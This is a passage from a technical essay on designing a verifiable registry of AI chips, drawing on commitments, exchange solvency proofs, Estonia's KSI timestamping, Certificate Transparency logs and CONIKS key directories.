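The hash has to cover the two numbers separately. If it covered only their sum, the foundry could publish a total of 25 instead of 45. It could tell an inspector who opened A that AB was 20 and CD was 5, and tell an inspector who opened C that AB was 0 and CD was 25. Both sums come to 25, so neither inspector would notice anything wrong unless they compared the numbers they were given.

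The foundry could also cheat with negative numbers, as the right-hand column shows. If it enters −25 in the filler leaf, C disappears from the total but remains on the list. An inspector who opens A sees 10, then 20, then a 0 for the other pair, and the sums are correct. Only someone who opens C or the filler leaf would see the −25. The foundry would therefore put the negative entry beside a chip whose owner does not want to check.

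In a plain sum tree, inspectors can simply reject any proof that contains a negative number. But a plain sum tree also reveals too much, because the proof for A shows B's computing power, which may be enough to identify its model. Later designs hide the numbers inside commitments that people can add without opening them. The usual kind is the Pedersen commitment:

C(v, r) = g^v × f^r

Here v is the hidden number, r is a random value that hides it, and g and f are fixed public values. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so C(10, r₁) × C(25, r₂) = C(35, r₁ + r₂). An outsider can multiply all the commitments to get a commitment to the total without learning any of the numbers.

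When the numbers are hidden, inspectors can no longer see a negative entry such as −25. The arithmetic also wraps around at a very large number q, so −25 is the same as q − 25. The foundry therefore has to prove that every number lies in a sensible range. It can do this by writing each number in binary, where 25 is 00011001. The foundry commits to each of the eight digits and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each one is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the hidden number. Eight binary digits can only represent 0 to 255, so a negative entry cannot pass. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes how Provisions, an early design for exchanges, commits to the digits of each customer's balance.

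### How cryptocurrency exchanges prove what they owe

Several exchanges have gone bankrupt without warning their customers. Major exchanges now publish proofs of solvency to reassure their customers. As Mohamed and Karame describe it, the exchange commits to every customer's balance, proves that the balances total at most X, and proves that it owns assets worth at least X. The first two steps are the proof of liabilities. Each customer can ask for an inclusion proof to check that the exchange counted their balance correctly.

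Provisions publishes a list of Pedersen commitments, one for each customer, so outsiders can count the customers. DAPOL+, a later design, puts such commitments in a Merkle tree and publishes only the root. *LPOR* (2026) instead publishes every balance under a coded name, so anyone can add up the balances and see that none is negative. This design is the simplest to check, but a foundry that did the same would reveal how many chips it had made.

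Binance, one of the largest exchanges, uses an ordinary Merkle tree without sums. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the balances in the leaves add up to the claimed total, and an auditor can check this proof quickly without seeing any balances. According to Mohamed and Karame, the systems at Kraken, OKX and Gate.io can be seen as adaptations of Binance's. The drawback is that the proof is slow to make, reportedly taking a 32-core machine about a minute for 700 customers. At that rate, a batch padded to 1,048,576 leaves would take about 25 hours, which is feasible for a foundry that publishes one batch a month.

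A foundry could also keep its total private by publishing a commitment to it and opening the commitment only to treaty inspectors, or by proving in zero knowledge that the total was below an agreed limit.

The exchanges' method relies on customers to check their own balances, because an exchange can leave out a balance and lower the total without breaking any of the sums. Earlier researchers argued that it was enough for a small share of customers, such as 0.05%, to check. Mohamed and Karame object that this assumes customers check at random. An exchange could try to predict who will check and tamper with the other balances.

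An insolvent exchange could also make a deal with a customer, which Mohamed and Karame call an off-the-books attack. The exchange enters the customer's balance as zero just before the proof. The customer agrees not to check, and in return gets to withdraw money before everyone else. The customer risks nothing, because if the exchange breaks its promise, the customer can still ask for an inclusion proof and complain of being cheated.

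An exchange would have to bribe customers to let it leave their balances out of the total, because they normally want their money counted. A smuggler or a government with a secret data centre would be glad to have its chips left out, so the foundry would not have to offer it anything. A chip registry therefore can't rely on owners to check the total the way an exchange relies on its customers.

Mohamed and Karame's remedy requires the customer to sign every change to a balance, and auditors can verify these signatures for all customers at once. A customer who wanted to help the exchange cheat would have to sign a withdrawal and give up any claim to the money. That would deter someone who hopes to be paid later, but not a smuggler, who has no claim they want to keep. If the foundry never entered the chip, there would be no change to sign, and inspectors could discover the omission only by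 finding the chip and asking the foundry for its record.

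## When batches are published: lessons from Estonia's state records

An inspector who checks a chip against a root from 2026 needs to know that the root really dates from 2026. Otherwise the foundry could write a false list in 2030, build a tree over it, and claim that the root was four years old. Whoever calculates a root can attach any date to it, so a trustworthy date has to come from other people who saw the root at the time.

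### Linking and printing

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses this problem for inventors. An inventor's paper notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages, so it is hard to slip in an entry later, but a digital file has no such protection. A timestamping service could sign the file's hash together with the date, but the inventor would have to trust the service not to sign a false date for a friend.

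Haber and Stornetta's solution was to link every certificate to the one before it. For request number n, the service issues the certificate Cₙ:

- Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)
- Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client, yₙ is the hash of the client's document, and Lₙ is the link to the previous request. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

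If a foundry makes request 500 and an inventor makes request 501, the inventor's certificate contains the foundry's hash. If the foundry later bribes the service to replace that hash, anyone with doubts can ask the inventor for certificate 501 and see that it doesn't match. The service can't issue a certificate dated next Friday, because it would have to include hashes that clients have not yet sent. A corrupt service could still invent a long chain of fake clients and hope that the doubter gives up before reaching a real one.

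In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed combining many clients' hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter every copy. Checking a path through the tree is also much faster than following a long chain of certificates.

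According to a message that May (1994) quoted on a mailing list, a team planned to close its trees more than once a minute and make the roots widely available. Surety started the first commercial service of this kind in January 1995.

### Estonia's hash calendar

Estonia uses a faster version called Keyless Signature Infrastructure (KSI), which the Estonian company Guardtime runs. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes how KSI collects hashes in one-second rounds.

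A government agency hashes each new record and sends the hash to an aggregation server. The server combines all the hashes from that second into a small tree and passes only the root to a higher-level server, which combines it with roots from other servers. At the top, one root covers every hash submitted in that second. The agency gets back a token with the hashes it needs for an inclusion proof. *Blockchains for Governmental Services* (Martinovic, Kello and Sluganovic, 2017) points out that the record never leaves the agency.

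Guardtime adds each second's root to the hash calendar, a Merkle tree with one leaf for every second since the start of 1970. The calendar now has about 1.8 billion leaves, so a path through it has at most 31 hashes.

The path also gives the time. In a calendar of eight seconds, numbered 0 to 7, the path from the root to second 5 goes right, left, right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for left gives 101, which is 5 in binary. Someone who claimed that the record came from second 4 would have to combine two of the hashes in the opposite order, and the result would not match the calendar's root.

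Guardtime's *KSI Service Disclosure Statement* (2025) promises times accurate to within one second and a new root in a newspaper every month. Suppose that in 2026 two people dispute a land registry entry from March 2020. A checker can settle whether anyone has changed the entry as follows:

1. Hash the entry.
2. Combine it with the hashes in the token to get the root for that second.
3. Combine that root with hashes from the calendar to get the root in a later newspaper.
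4. Find the newspaper in a library and compare.

The checker may need to ask Guardtime for the calendar hashes in step 3, but doesn't need to trust them, because false hashes would not lead to the root in the newspaper. The check uses no secret key and would still work if Guardtime closed, as long as someone kept the hashes.

Trust in Guardtime matters more in a token's first weeks, because the token relies on a digital signature until the next monthly root appears. Even after that, Guardtime's software by default checks tokens against a file that Guardtime distributes, and it authenticates that file with a certificate. A foreign inspector would be wiser to supply the root from the newspaper, which the software also allows.

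Martinovic and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over the trusted operators of a private blockchain can manipulate it quickly and go unnoticed. In Estonia, the newspaper limits that danger to roughly the last month of records. Independent copies of the calendar would reduce it further, and at 32 bytes a second, each copy grows by only about one gigabyte a year.

Old timestamps also depend on the hash function. Guardtime states that collisions discovered later would not harm tokens that already lead to a published root. This makes sense because a forger would have to match an existing hash, but a more serious break could make that possible. Bayer and colleagues therefore recommend using a new method to timestamp the document and its old certificate together before the old method fails. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta had mistakenly thought that renewing the certificate alone was enough.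 A foundry would make the same mistake if it only published a new hash of its old root. It should instead rebuild the tree from the original records and salts, which it can do only if it has kept them all.

### What Estonia has shown

Estonia has a strong reason to protect its registries. Priisalu explains in *Implementation of Blockchain technologies in Estonian government* that the registry entry is the primary source of a person's rights and the documents are secondary. Most documents have no paper original, so an official who altered an entry could change who owns a house, and there might be no paper deed to contradict the change.

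Martinovic and colleagues list the systems that use KSI as the business, property and succession registries, the digital court files and the official announcements. Their study is academic, but the Estonian government helped fund it, and a Guardtime employee supplied its system diagram. Priisalu adds the marital property registry, system logs, and the transaction logs of X-Road, the network through which Estonian agencies exchange data.

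The vendor's lists are longer. Guardtime (2019) adds health records, the State Gazette and a "Surveillance / Tracking Information System", and an undated Guardtime page adds the population registry. The accounts also differ on which records came first. Priisalu names the official announcements and the marital property registry, while ForkLog quotes a PwC text that says the work began with the succession registry in 2012.

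There is much less evidence about what the system has caught. e-Estonia's *KSI blockchain*, a page on the country's official showcase site, claims that not even the government can manipulate the data "and get away with it", but gives no example of anyone who tried. In an announcement that The Blockchain reposted, the head of Estonia's eHealth Foundation said KSI let the foundation react to incidents immediately, which describes what the system can do rather than a particular case. There seems to be no public account of the calendar exposing an official who altered a registry entry. The system may have deterred people from trying, nobody may have had much reason to try, or agencies may have dealt with cases quietly.

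Much of the published argument is about whether KSI should be called a "blockchain". Gerard (2017), in *Estonia's smartcard security problem is probably not blockchain-related*, argues that it should not. Semenzin, Rozas Domingo and Hassan (2022), in *Blockchain-based application at a governmental level*, found that experts inside and outside Estonia's institutions hold clearly contrasting views, depending on whether they favour blockchains with approved operators or public ones. For a chip registry, the name matters less than whether people outside the operator's control hold the roots.

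Estonia's experience is therefore good evidence that a state can timestamp its records every second for years at a manageable cost, but weak evidence that the method would expose a government that tried to change them.

### Dating a batch of chips

If a foundry publishes a root at time t, the records under it existed by t. To show that the foundry fixed them after some earlier time, it can include a public value that nobody could have known before then. Kidnappers use the same idea when they photograph a hostage with today's newspaper. The public value could be the hash of the latest Bitcoin block, for example, and the foundry would add it to every leaf:

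leaf = H(salt ‖ public value ‖ record)

If the foundry combined the value only with the finished root, it could have built the rest of the tree months earlier. The foundry could hash together values from several sources in case one source leaks its values in advance, since the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the values is.

Suppose the public value appears at 00:00 on 14 March and the foundry publishes the root 24 hours later. Everyone then knows that the foundry calculated the leaves on 14 March. If researchers found a weakness in the hash function, the foundry would have one day, rather than years, to search for two lists with the same root. Parties to a treaty can include a value of this kind in their declarations to show that the declarations are recent.

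The public value doesn't show that the chips are new, because the foundry could copy an old record into the new batch. Haber and Stornetta recognised that if time passes between a document's creation and its timestamp, the timestamp can show only that nobody back-dated the document. They suggested making the timestamp part of creating the document, as when a telephone switch requires data from the last call before it connects the next one.

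A foundry could do something similar when it writes the ECID, by blowing 64 more fuses to store a short code derived from that day's public value. Anyone who read the code would know that the foundry had not finished the chip before that day. A smuggler with a way to blow fuses would almost certainly be unable to change it to another day's code, because the chance that blowing more fuses could turn one random 64-bit code into another is about one in 100 million.

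The exposure window is the time between a die's test and the publication of its root. During that time, an insider can alter the record and no root will reveal it. A short window helps most when the motive for tampering arises later. Haber and Stornetta describe business documents as "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody knows at the time which ones will turn out to be incriminating. Most chip records are like this, because a foundry rarely knows on the day it tests a die whether someone will smuggle it. Even the shortest window doesn't help if a government has chips left off the list from the start.

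### How often to publish

The table compares four schedules, on the assumption that the foundry pads every batch to the same size and publishes at the end of each period, even if it has made no chips. The figures for wafer lots are based on a machine that tests one die a minute, so a lot of 1,500 dies takes 25 hours.

| Schedule | Longest exposure window | What outsiders learn about production | If the foundry stops publishing |
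|---|---|---|---|
| Each wafer lot, when ready | About 25 hours | How many lots it finishes, and when | Nobody can be sure, since no date is due |
| Daily | 24 hours | The day of each opened record | People can tell within a day |
| Monthly | 31 days | The month of each opened record | People can tell within a month |
| Quarterly | 92 days | The quarter of each opened record | People can tell within three months |

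Publishing one root per lot reveals the most. If 40 roots appear in a week and a typical lot has 1,125 working dies, outsiders can estimate that the foundry made about 45,000 working dies. Padding doesn't prevent this, because outsiders are counting roots rather than leaves.

Even on a fixed schedule, every inclusion proof leads to the root for a particular period. With daily batches, an inspector can tell which day a die passed its test, although the foundry hasn't disclosed the date. Exact dates, combined with lot numbers, help competitors estimate the rate of production. Monthly batches are better in this respect because they reveal only the month.

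Quarterly publication leaves too much time for tampering. A chip tested in early January could be in a customer's server before the root appears at the end of March, and an insider would have had most of that time to change the foundry's record of where it sent the die.

The strongest reason for a fixed schedule is that people notice when a root is missing. A foundry that publishes whenever a batch is ready can always claim that the next one isn't ready. An insider could hold a batch back while altering it, and an order to stop publishing might go unnoticed for months. With a daily schedule, outsiders can ask about a missing root the next morning. Server failures will cause false alarms, so the foundry should say in advance how late a root can be and explain every delay.

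Daily publication seems the best choice of the four. Its window is about as short as with wafer lots, but it doesn't reveal the number of lots, and a year of roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes. The foundry would have less time to catch mistakes, so it would probably have to add corrections to later batches more often, although the padding would hide them from outsiders.

If the foundry published daily batches and wanted to prove its totals the way Binance does, it would also need smaller trees, because the proof for a full-sized batch would take 25 hours. The proof for a tree with 65,536 leaves would take about an hour and a half.

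A foundry that preferred to publish monthly could separate timestamping from publication, as Estonia does. Its test machines would hash each record as they wrote the ECID, and the foundry would send one combined hash every hour to an outside timestamping service. An insider would then have an hour, rather than a month, to alter a record without detection. The foundry would also have to send a hash in hours with no new records, or the service could see when production stopped.

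### Where to publish

Wherever the foundry publishes, a date alone doesn't prove that it has only one list. It could timestamp ten versions of a batch on the same day and later reveal whichever suited it, and the date would still be genuine. To prevent this, the foundry should announce in advance where its roots will appear and how it will number them, and inspectors should accept exactly one root for each date. This is easier with a fixed schedule, because everyone knows how many roots there should be.

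Newspapers make a second version hard to hide, since thousands of readers get the same page. A library copy from 2026 will also probably be readable in 2060 without any software. But printing is slow, and a daily notice would cost more than a monthly one. A government may also control the press in its own country, so the foundry should use newspapers from several countries.

Public blockchains are faster and suit a daily root. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and anyone can keep a copy. Martinovic and colleagues explain that an attacker changing an old block must redo the work for that block and every later one, which gets harder as the chain grows. Someone who controlled most of the computing power could still interfere with new blocks. A private blockchain would be a poor substitute because its operator can reverse transactions and modify data. Bitcoin's block times are only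 approximate, though, and nobody can promise it will still be running in 2060. A government hostile to cryptocurrencies might also refuse to accept its records as evidence.

Timestamping authorities offer legal standing. In the European Union, qualified authorities have to meet legal requirements. SK ID Solutions' *Timestamping service new extension called Qualified Certificate Statements (qcStatements)* (2026) announced that from 29 June 2026 the company's signed timestamps would include a statement that they come from a qualified authority. EU rules on EUR-Lex also call for termination plans, so that earlier timestamps keep their value if an authority goes bankrupt. Guardtime's KSI service lost its qualified status on 12 June 2025, although its timestamps work the same way as before.

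An ordinary authority can sign a false date, which is the problem Haber and Stornetta began with. Using several authorities makes this harder. Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's own hash to select witnesses at random, so that a cheat could not pick accomplices. But a foundry could get around a small panel. If one witness in ten were corrupt and the hash determined a panel of six, it would take about a million attempts to get six corrupt witnesses. The foundry could make each attempt by changing the salt of one filler leaf, which requires computing only a few hashes. A chip registry would do better to have a fixed list of authorities in rival countries and require all of these authorities to sign every root.

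The foundry could publish in several places. It could put each daily root on a public blockchain and have authorities in two or three countries sign it. At the end of the month, it could build a small tree over the daily roots and print that tree's root in newspapers. Checking a chip's record against the printed root would take only five more hashes, or 160 bytes, than checking it against the daily root. A treaty could let each party name one of the newspapers, so that every government had a printed copy from a source it had chosen.

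## Web certificate logs: proving that nothing was removed

nacicankaya's model for the chip record is Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates. nacicankaya puts the number of certificates logged since 2013 at over 2.5 billion, but that figure is well out of date. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, a page from a company that keeps a database of the logs' full history, gives over 18 billion. Several logs have also failed in public, so there is better evidence than in Estonia of what happens when a committed record turns out to be wrong.

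A web certificate is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority it trusts. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates. A false certificate lets an attacker impersonate a website, and the attacker could use it against a few people without anyone else finding out.

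Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, trace Certificate Transparency to the DigiNotar attack. It lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, search the logs for false certificates and hold the authority that issued them to account. They stress that it doesn't prevent false certificates from being issued.

### From submission to signed root

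A new certificate goes through these steps:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs. Each log accepts only certificates that lead back to an authority on its list, which keeps out spam.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed time. This time is the maximum merge delay, traditionally 24 hours.
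3. The authority puts the signed timestamps into the final certificate.
4. The log adds the entry at the right-hand end of its tree and publishes a signed tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root.
5. When somebody visits the website, the browser checks the signed timestamps and rejects the certificate if it has too few.

Anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, the timestamp is signed evidence that the log's operator broke its promise to include the certificate. A foundry that shipped chips before publishing their batch could give buyers a similar receipt.

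The standard from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, also requires a log to sign a fresh tree head even when it has received nothing new, so outsiders can tell a log with no new entries from one that has stalled. It limits how often a log may sign because an operator could otherwise give each visitor a unique tree head and use it to track them.

Independent programs called monitors download all the entries, rebuild the tree and compare their root with the signed one.

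### A consistency proof from four chips to seven

An inclusion proof shows that one record is under a root, but the log might have removed other records since yesterday. A monitor can rule this out by downloading the whole log, or by checking a consistency proof, which needs only a few hashes.

Suppose a keeper has a list of four chips, 204, 317, 388 and 451, and then adds 529, 612 and 745. With the toy hash from the first section, the two trees look like this:

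| Level | Four chips | Seven chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 921, 170, 353, 952 | 921, 170, 353, 952, 646, 705, 414 |
| Hashes of two leaves | 118, 240 | 118, 240, 508 |
| Halves of the larger tree | – | 537, 233 |
| Root | 537 | 627 |

Certificate logs split a list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, so the seven chips divide into four and three. The last leaf, 414, has no partner, so it moves up a level unchanged and combines with 508.

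An auditor who wrote down 537 on Monday and sees 627 on Tuesday asks for a consistency proof. The keeper sends one number, 233, the combined hash of the three new chips. The auditor calculates 37 × 537 + 59 × 233 + 11 = 33,627 and keeps the last three digits, 627. Monday's root is part of the calculation, so Tuesday's tree must still contain the first four records, unchanged and in the same order.

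Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through the same case with letters, and their proof also consists of a single hash. (Log operators have not adopted version 2.0, but its tree follows the same rules as the version they use.)

If the keeper had changed 388 to 390 before adding the new chips, the left half would come to 255 and the new root to 193. The keeper would then need a number that leads from 537 to 193. With the toy hash, a little algebra gives 107. Nobody knows how to find such a number for SHA-256.

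The proof is this short because four records fill exactly one half of the new tree. If the auditor's old root covered only three chips, the keeper would need to send 118, 353, 952 and 233. The auditor would combine 118 with 353 to check the old root, then use all four numbers to reach 627. A proof for a tree of n records needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, plus one. For a log with 65 million entries, that is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

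### Split views

Consistency proofs do not stop a keeper from maintaining two lists. The keeper could show American inspectors the root 627 and Chinese inspectors the root 193, then add the same new chips to both lists every day. Each government would receive valid consistency proofs for the list it had seen.

Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can present a split view, showing different versions of itself to different users, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. An earlier draft by Laurie was more optimistic because people can detect a split view by comparing roots and consistency proofs, but this works only if somebody makes the comparison.

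The two governments need to compare roots only once to catch the keeper. If they hold different roots for the same number of records, they have two contradictory statements signed by the keeper. If their roots are for different numbers of records, they can ask the keeper for a consistency proof between them, which it won't be able to produce. The keeper also can't merge the lists later, so it has to keep the two governments from ever comparing roots. Rival governments that distrust the keeper are well placed to catch it if they are willing to exchange their 32-byte roots.

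Browsers have reduced the danger by requiring several logs. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. The logs must belong to at least two operators, so an attacker who wants to hide a false certificate has to corrupt more than one operator. According to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 post on Chrome's policy mailing list, most authorities mainly use logs run by only three operators, Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

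This defence is harder to apply to chips. Any log can check and record any certificate, but a foundry is the original source of its own production record. A second company could keep a copy of the foundry's roots without knowing whether they were complete.

Google used to require that one of the logs be its own. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome dropped this rule in April 2022, after it had started auditing signed timestamps in March 2021. In *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), a Chrome engineer describes Chrome's own monitor, which checks in near real time that logs include the certificates their operators promised to include and that each log's tree is consistent. Chrome's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Google is therefore the main party able to compare what different people see in the logs.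 That works for a browser, but China would be unlikely to accept it in a treaty.

Browsers could also exchange roots with websites or with each other, which is called gossip. Monitor operators compare their findings on a public mailing list, but no major browser seems to use gossip in 2026.

The remaining defence is the witness, an independent party that signs roots. A witness keeps a record of the last root it signed. When the log sends a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. Users reject any root without enough witness signatures.

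If there are n witnesses and every root needs k signatures, two contradictory roots need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, a split view requires three dishonest witnesses if each root needs four signatures, but only one if each root needs three.

Chrome's policy doesn't require witness signatures in 2026, but they may come with a proposed redesign. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, would make public logging part of the certificate itself. The March version provides for "cosigners", services that sign views of a log to vouch for its correct operation.

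Witnesses would suit a chip registry better than a second log. They check hashes without needing to see any chip records, so the United States, China and several neutral countries could each run a witness without learning what the foundry makes.

### Cheaper logs and shorter delays

The original design has become expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that also runs logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt's old-style logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. Each log covered six months of certificates and needed a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. One test log failed when its database reached the software's limit of 16 tebibytes.

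The new design, which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023, stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile contains 256 hashes or certificates, and any web server can send it without calculating anything. McPherrin (2025) reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that during a year of tests, a single server handled all the writing for each log. Valsorda's own log costs an estimated $10,000 a year.

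MerkleMap disputes the comparison, claiming to keep the full history in one conventional database for far less than a million dollars a year. It also objects that the new logs can't look up a proof from a certificate's hash. Aas points out that the new signed timestamps can include the entry's position in the tree, which is enough to find the proof. This dispute hardly matters for a chip registry, since ten million chips would be a small list in either design.

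The change in timing is more useful to a foundry. Under the old design, a log returned a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate later, and several important logs missed their deadlines. The logs that Let's Encrypt tested add the certificate before they return the timestamp, so there is no deadline to miss. Chrome began accepting new-style logs in 2025, and *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set their maximum merge delay at one minute. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only new-style logs.

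A foundry could follow the same order by publishing the root that covers a chip before shipping the chip. With daily batches, this would delay each chip by at most about a day. Once a chip left the factory, an insider could no longer edit its record unnoticed.

### A single wrong bit

On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The root it calculated did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who operated Cert Spotter, saw the alert the next morning, reported it to the mailing list, and later that day traced the problem to entry 65,562,066.

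*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes the search for the cause. The correct hash of that entry was not in the tree, so Ayer flipped each bit of the hash in turn and checked whether the result was in the tree. Flipping the last bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed root. The two hashes in Ayer's message to the list show that the byte should have been 10110111 but was 10110110.

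DigiCert confirmed that the bit had changed before it signed the tree head, but it could not repair the log. It could have kept the signed root only by finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can do. Correcting the hash would have meant publishing a second root for the same number of entries, as a dishonest log operator would.

Chrome stopped treating Yeti 2022 as a current log on 21 July. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, wrote that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and that hardware faults or cosmic rays can cause such errors. Web users noticed nothing, because the certificates also had signed timestamps from other logs.

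Secretly replacing a certificate would have triggered the same alert, but Ayer could rule that out from the number of bits that differed. The hash of a different certificate would differ from the correct one in about 128 of its 256 bits, and the chance that it would differ in exactly one is about 1 in 2^248.

Somebody with access to DigiCert's server could have flipped the bit deliberately to put the log out of service. Nothing suggests that anyone did, and a log of public certificates would be an odd target. But a government that regretted joining a chip registry might well damage the registry, blame a cosmic ray, and offer to start a new one.

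A chip registry could survive this kind of damage better than Yeti 2022 did. The foundry could open the damaged record, and inspectors could check that its hash differed from the leaf in the tree by only one bit. The leaf would still be good evidence of what the record contained, because a forger would need around 2^248 attempts to find another record with a hash that close. Treaty parties could agree in advance to accept single-bit mismatches, so that an accident would not give anyone an excuse to abandon the list.

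Other failures show the value of outside copies. Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data from Google's copy, according to the incident report *Oak 2022* (2022). DigiCert, however, could not recover the databases of two more Yeti logs that failed in September 2022, and DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that both had to be retired. Messages in *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022) show that Google and a public search service both had copies of one of these logs, but neither copy was up to date.

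A foundry can't let outsiders copy its records, but it could give them the salted leaves so that, after an accident, they could tell which leaf had changed. However, once outsiders have the leaves, a leaked salt key would expose the whole batch.

### What secrecy takes away

The IETF's standard prohibits log operators from putting conditions on who may retrieve or share their data. A chip registry would restrict access to its records, so outsiders could not rebuild its trees from them and would depend on consistency proofs far more than certificate monitors do.

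They also could not search for false entries. According to Ayer, most false certificates went unnoticed before Certificate Transparency, which has since led browsers to stop trusting several certificate authorities. A domain owner can easily recognise a false certificate because it knows which certificates it asked for. Nobody could check a secret production record this way, except perhaps the customer who ordered the chips.

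Browsers also reject unlogged certificates automatically, which gives the authority a strong reason to log them. But a chip that the foundry leaves off its list runs just as well as a listed one, so the foundry loses nothing by omitting it unless buyers or inspectors refuse unlisted chips.

Certificate logs are also temporary. An operator can close a log once its certificates have expired, and browsers can retire a broken log because other logs remain. A chip registry may be needed to settle disputes about chips that are ten or twenty years old, and there may be no other registry to replace it.

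A signed tree head includes the number of entries, so TSMC could copy that format only if it also padded its batches to a fixed size.

### What bare roots guarantee

nacicankaya doesn't mention consistency proofs. How much protection TSMC's roots would give without them depends on what each root covers.

If each root covers only the new batch, no consistency proof is needed. Monday's root commits TSMC to Monday's batch whatever it does later, so TSMC can remove a chip only by disowning a root it has already published. Outsiders need to keep every root so that TSMC can't quietly drop one.

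If each root covers the whole list so far, as in a certificate log, the roots alone guarantee less. Suppose TSMC published the root 537 on Monday, then changed the entry for chip 388, added three other chips, and published 193 on Tuesday. Nobody could tell from the two roots that it had done more than add chips. An owner with Monday's inclusion proof could still expose the change, but an inspector who received only the latest list would not know that anything was missing.

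TSMC could close this gap later, because it can calculate a consistency proof for any two old roots as long as it has kept the hashes. Inspectors in 2030 could ask for proofs linking every root since 2026, and TSMC could not produce a proof spanning a day when it had altered an older record. But the inspectors would learn of the change up to four years late, and TSMC could claim to have lost the hashes.

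A better arrangement would keep the records in separate padded batches and put the daily roots in their own public log. Anyone could download that log and rebuild its tree, since it would contain nothing secret. Witnesses could sign its tree heads, and the number of entries would reveal only how many days had passed. After a year, a consistency proof would need at most ten hashes. Outsiders would notice if TSMC removed a day's root or showed two versions of it, but they still could not look inside a batch for a false record.

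## Messaging key directories: checking your own hidden record

Messaging services' directories of encryption keys are the closest systems in use today to a secret chip registry with public roots. A directory hides everyone's record from outsiders, but each user's phone can check its own record against a published root. These checks partly solve a problem that a secret chip registry shares, which is that outsiders can't search the records for false entries the way domain owners can search certificate logs.

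### The key swap

When Bob sends Alice a message on WhatsApp, his phone encrypts it with Alice's public key, and only the private key on Alice's phone can decrypt it. Bob's phone gets the public key from WhatsApp's server. If the server sends an eavesdropper's key instead, the eavesdropper can read the message, re-encrypt it with Alice's real key and pass it on. The encryption still works throughout, and neither Alice nor Bob notices anything.

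For years, the only defence was for two users to compare keys themselves. According to WhatsApp (2023), users do this by scanning a QR code or reading out a 60-digit number, but few could keep it up. They have to repeat the comparison whenever someone reinstalls the app or changes phones, and a group of 50 has 1,225 pairs to compare.

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the provider commit to its whole directory and that each user's software check its own entry. At regular intervals, called epochs, the provider builds a tree over the directory and signs the root together with the hash of the previous signed root. In every epoch, Alice's phone looks up the record under her name and warns her if it finds a key she doesn't recognise. Bob's phone checks that the key it received for Alice lies under the same root. To deceive Bob, the provider must then either put the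 false key where Alice's phone will see it or show the two phones different roots.

### A single place for every name

In the shuffled tree that a foundry might use for a batch, a record can be anywhere, so the foundry would have to open every leaf to prove that a chip was not in the tree. CONIKS instead turns each name into a string of bits and follows them from the root, going left for 0 and right for 1. Each name has only one possible place, so the provider can prove whether it is listed by showing what is there.

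If the bits were an ordinary hash of the name, an attacker could guess which names lay beside a known entry, as with unsalted ECIDs. The provider therefore uses a verifiable random function (VRF), a keyed hash whose output it can prove correct:

- (position, proof) = VRF(secret key, name)
- Verify(public key, name, position, proof) accepts or rejects.

Only the holder of the secret key can calculate a name's position, but anyone with the public key can check it. Only one position passes the check for each name.

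CONIKS gets nearly the same effect from a digital signature. The provider signs the name, and the hash of the signature is the name's position. Alice can verify the signature and hash it herself, but only the provider can produce it. Melara and colleagues warn that the scheme must allow only one valid signature per name, because otherwise the provider could give Alice two positions and keep a different key in each. With one position per name, a foundry could not list the same die twice in a batch.

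### Proving that a chip is not listed

Suppose a keeper has listed chips 204, 317, 388 and 451, and its VRF gives them the three-bit positions 001, 011, 100 and 101. A leaf now has to fix its position as well as its record, so the keeper takes the old toy hash of the record, adds seven times the position (read as a binary number) and keeps the last three digits. An empty branch always has the hash 100.

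| Branch | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
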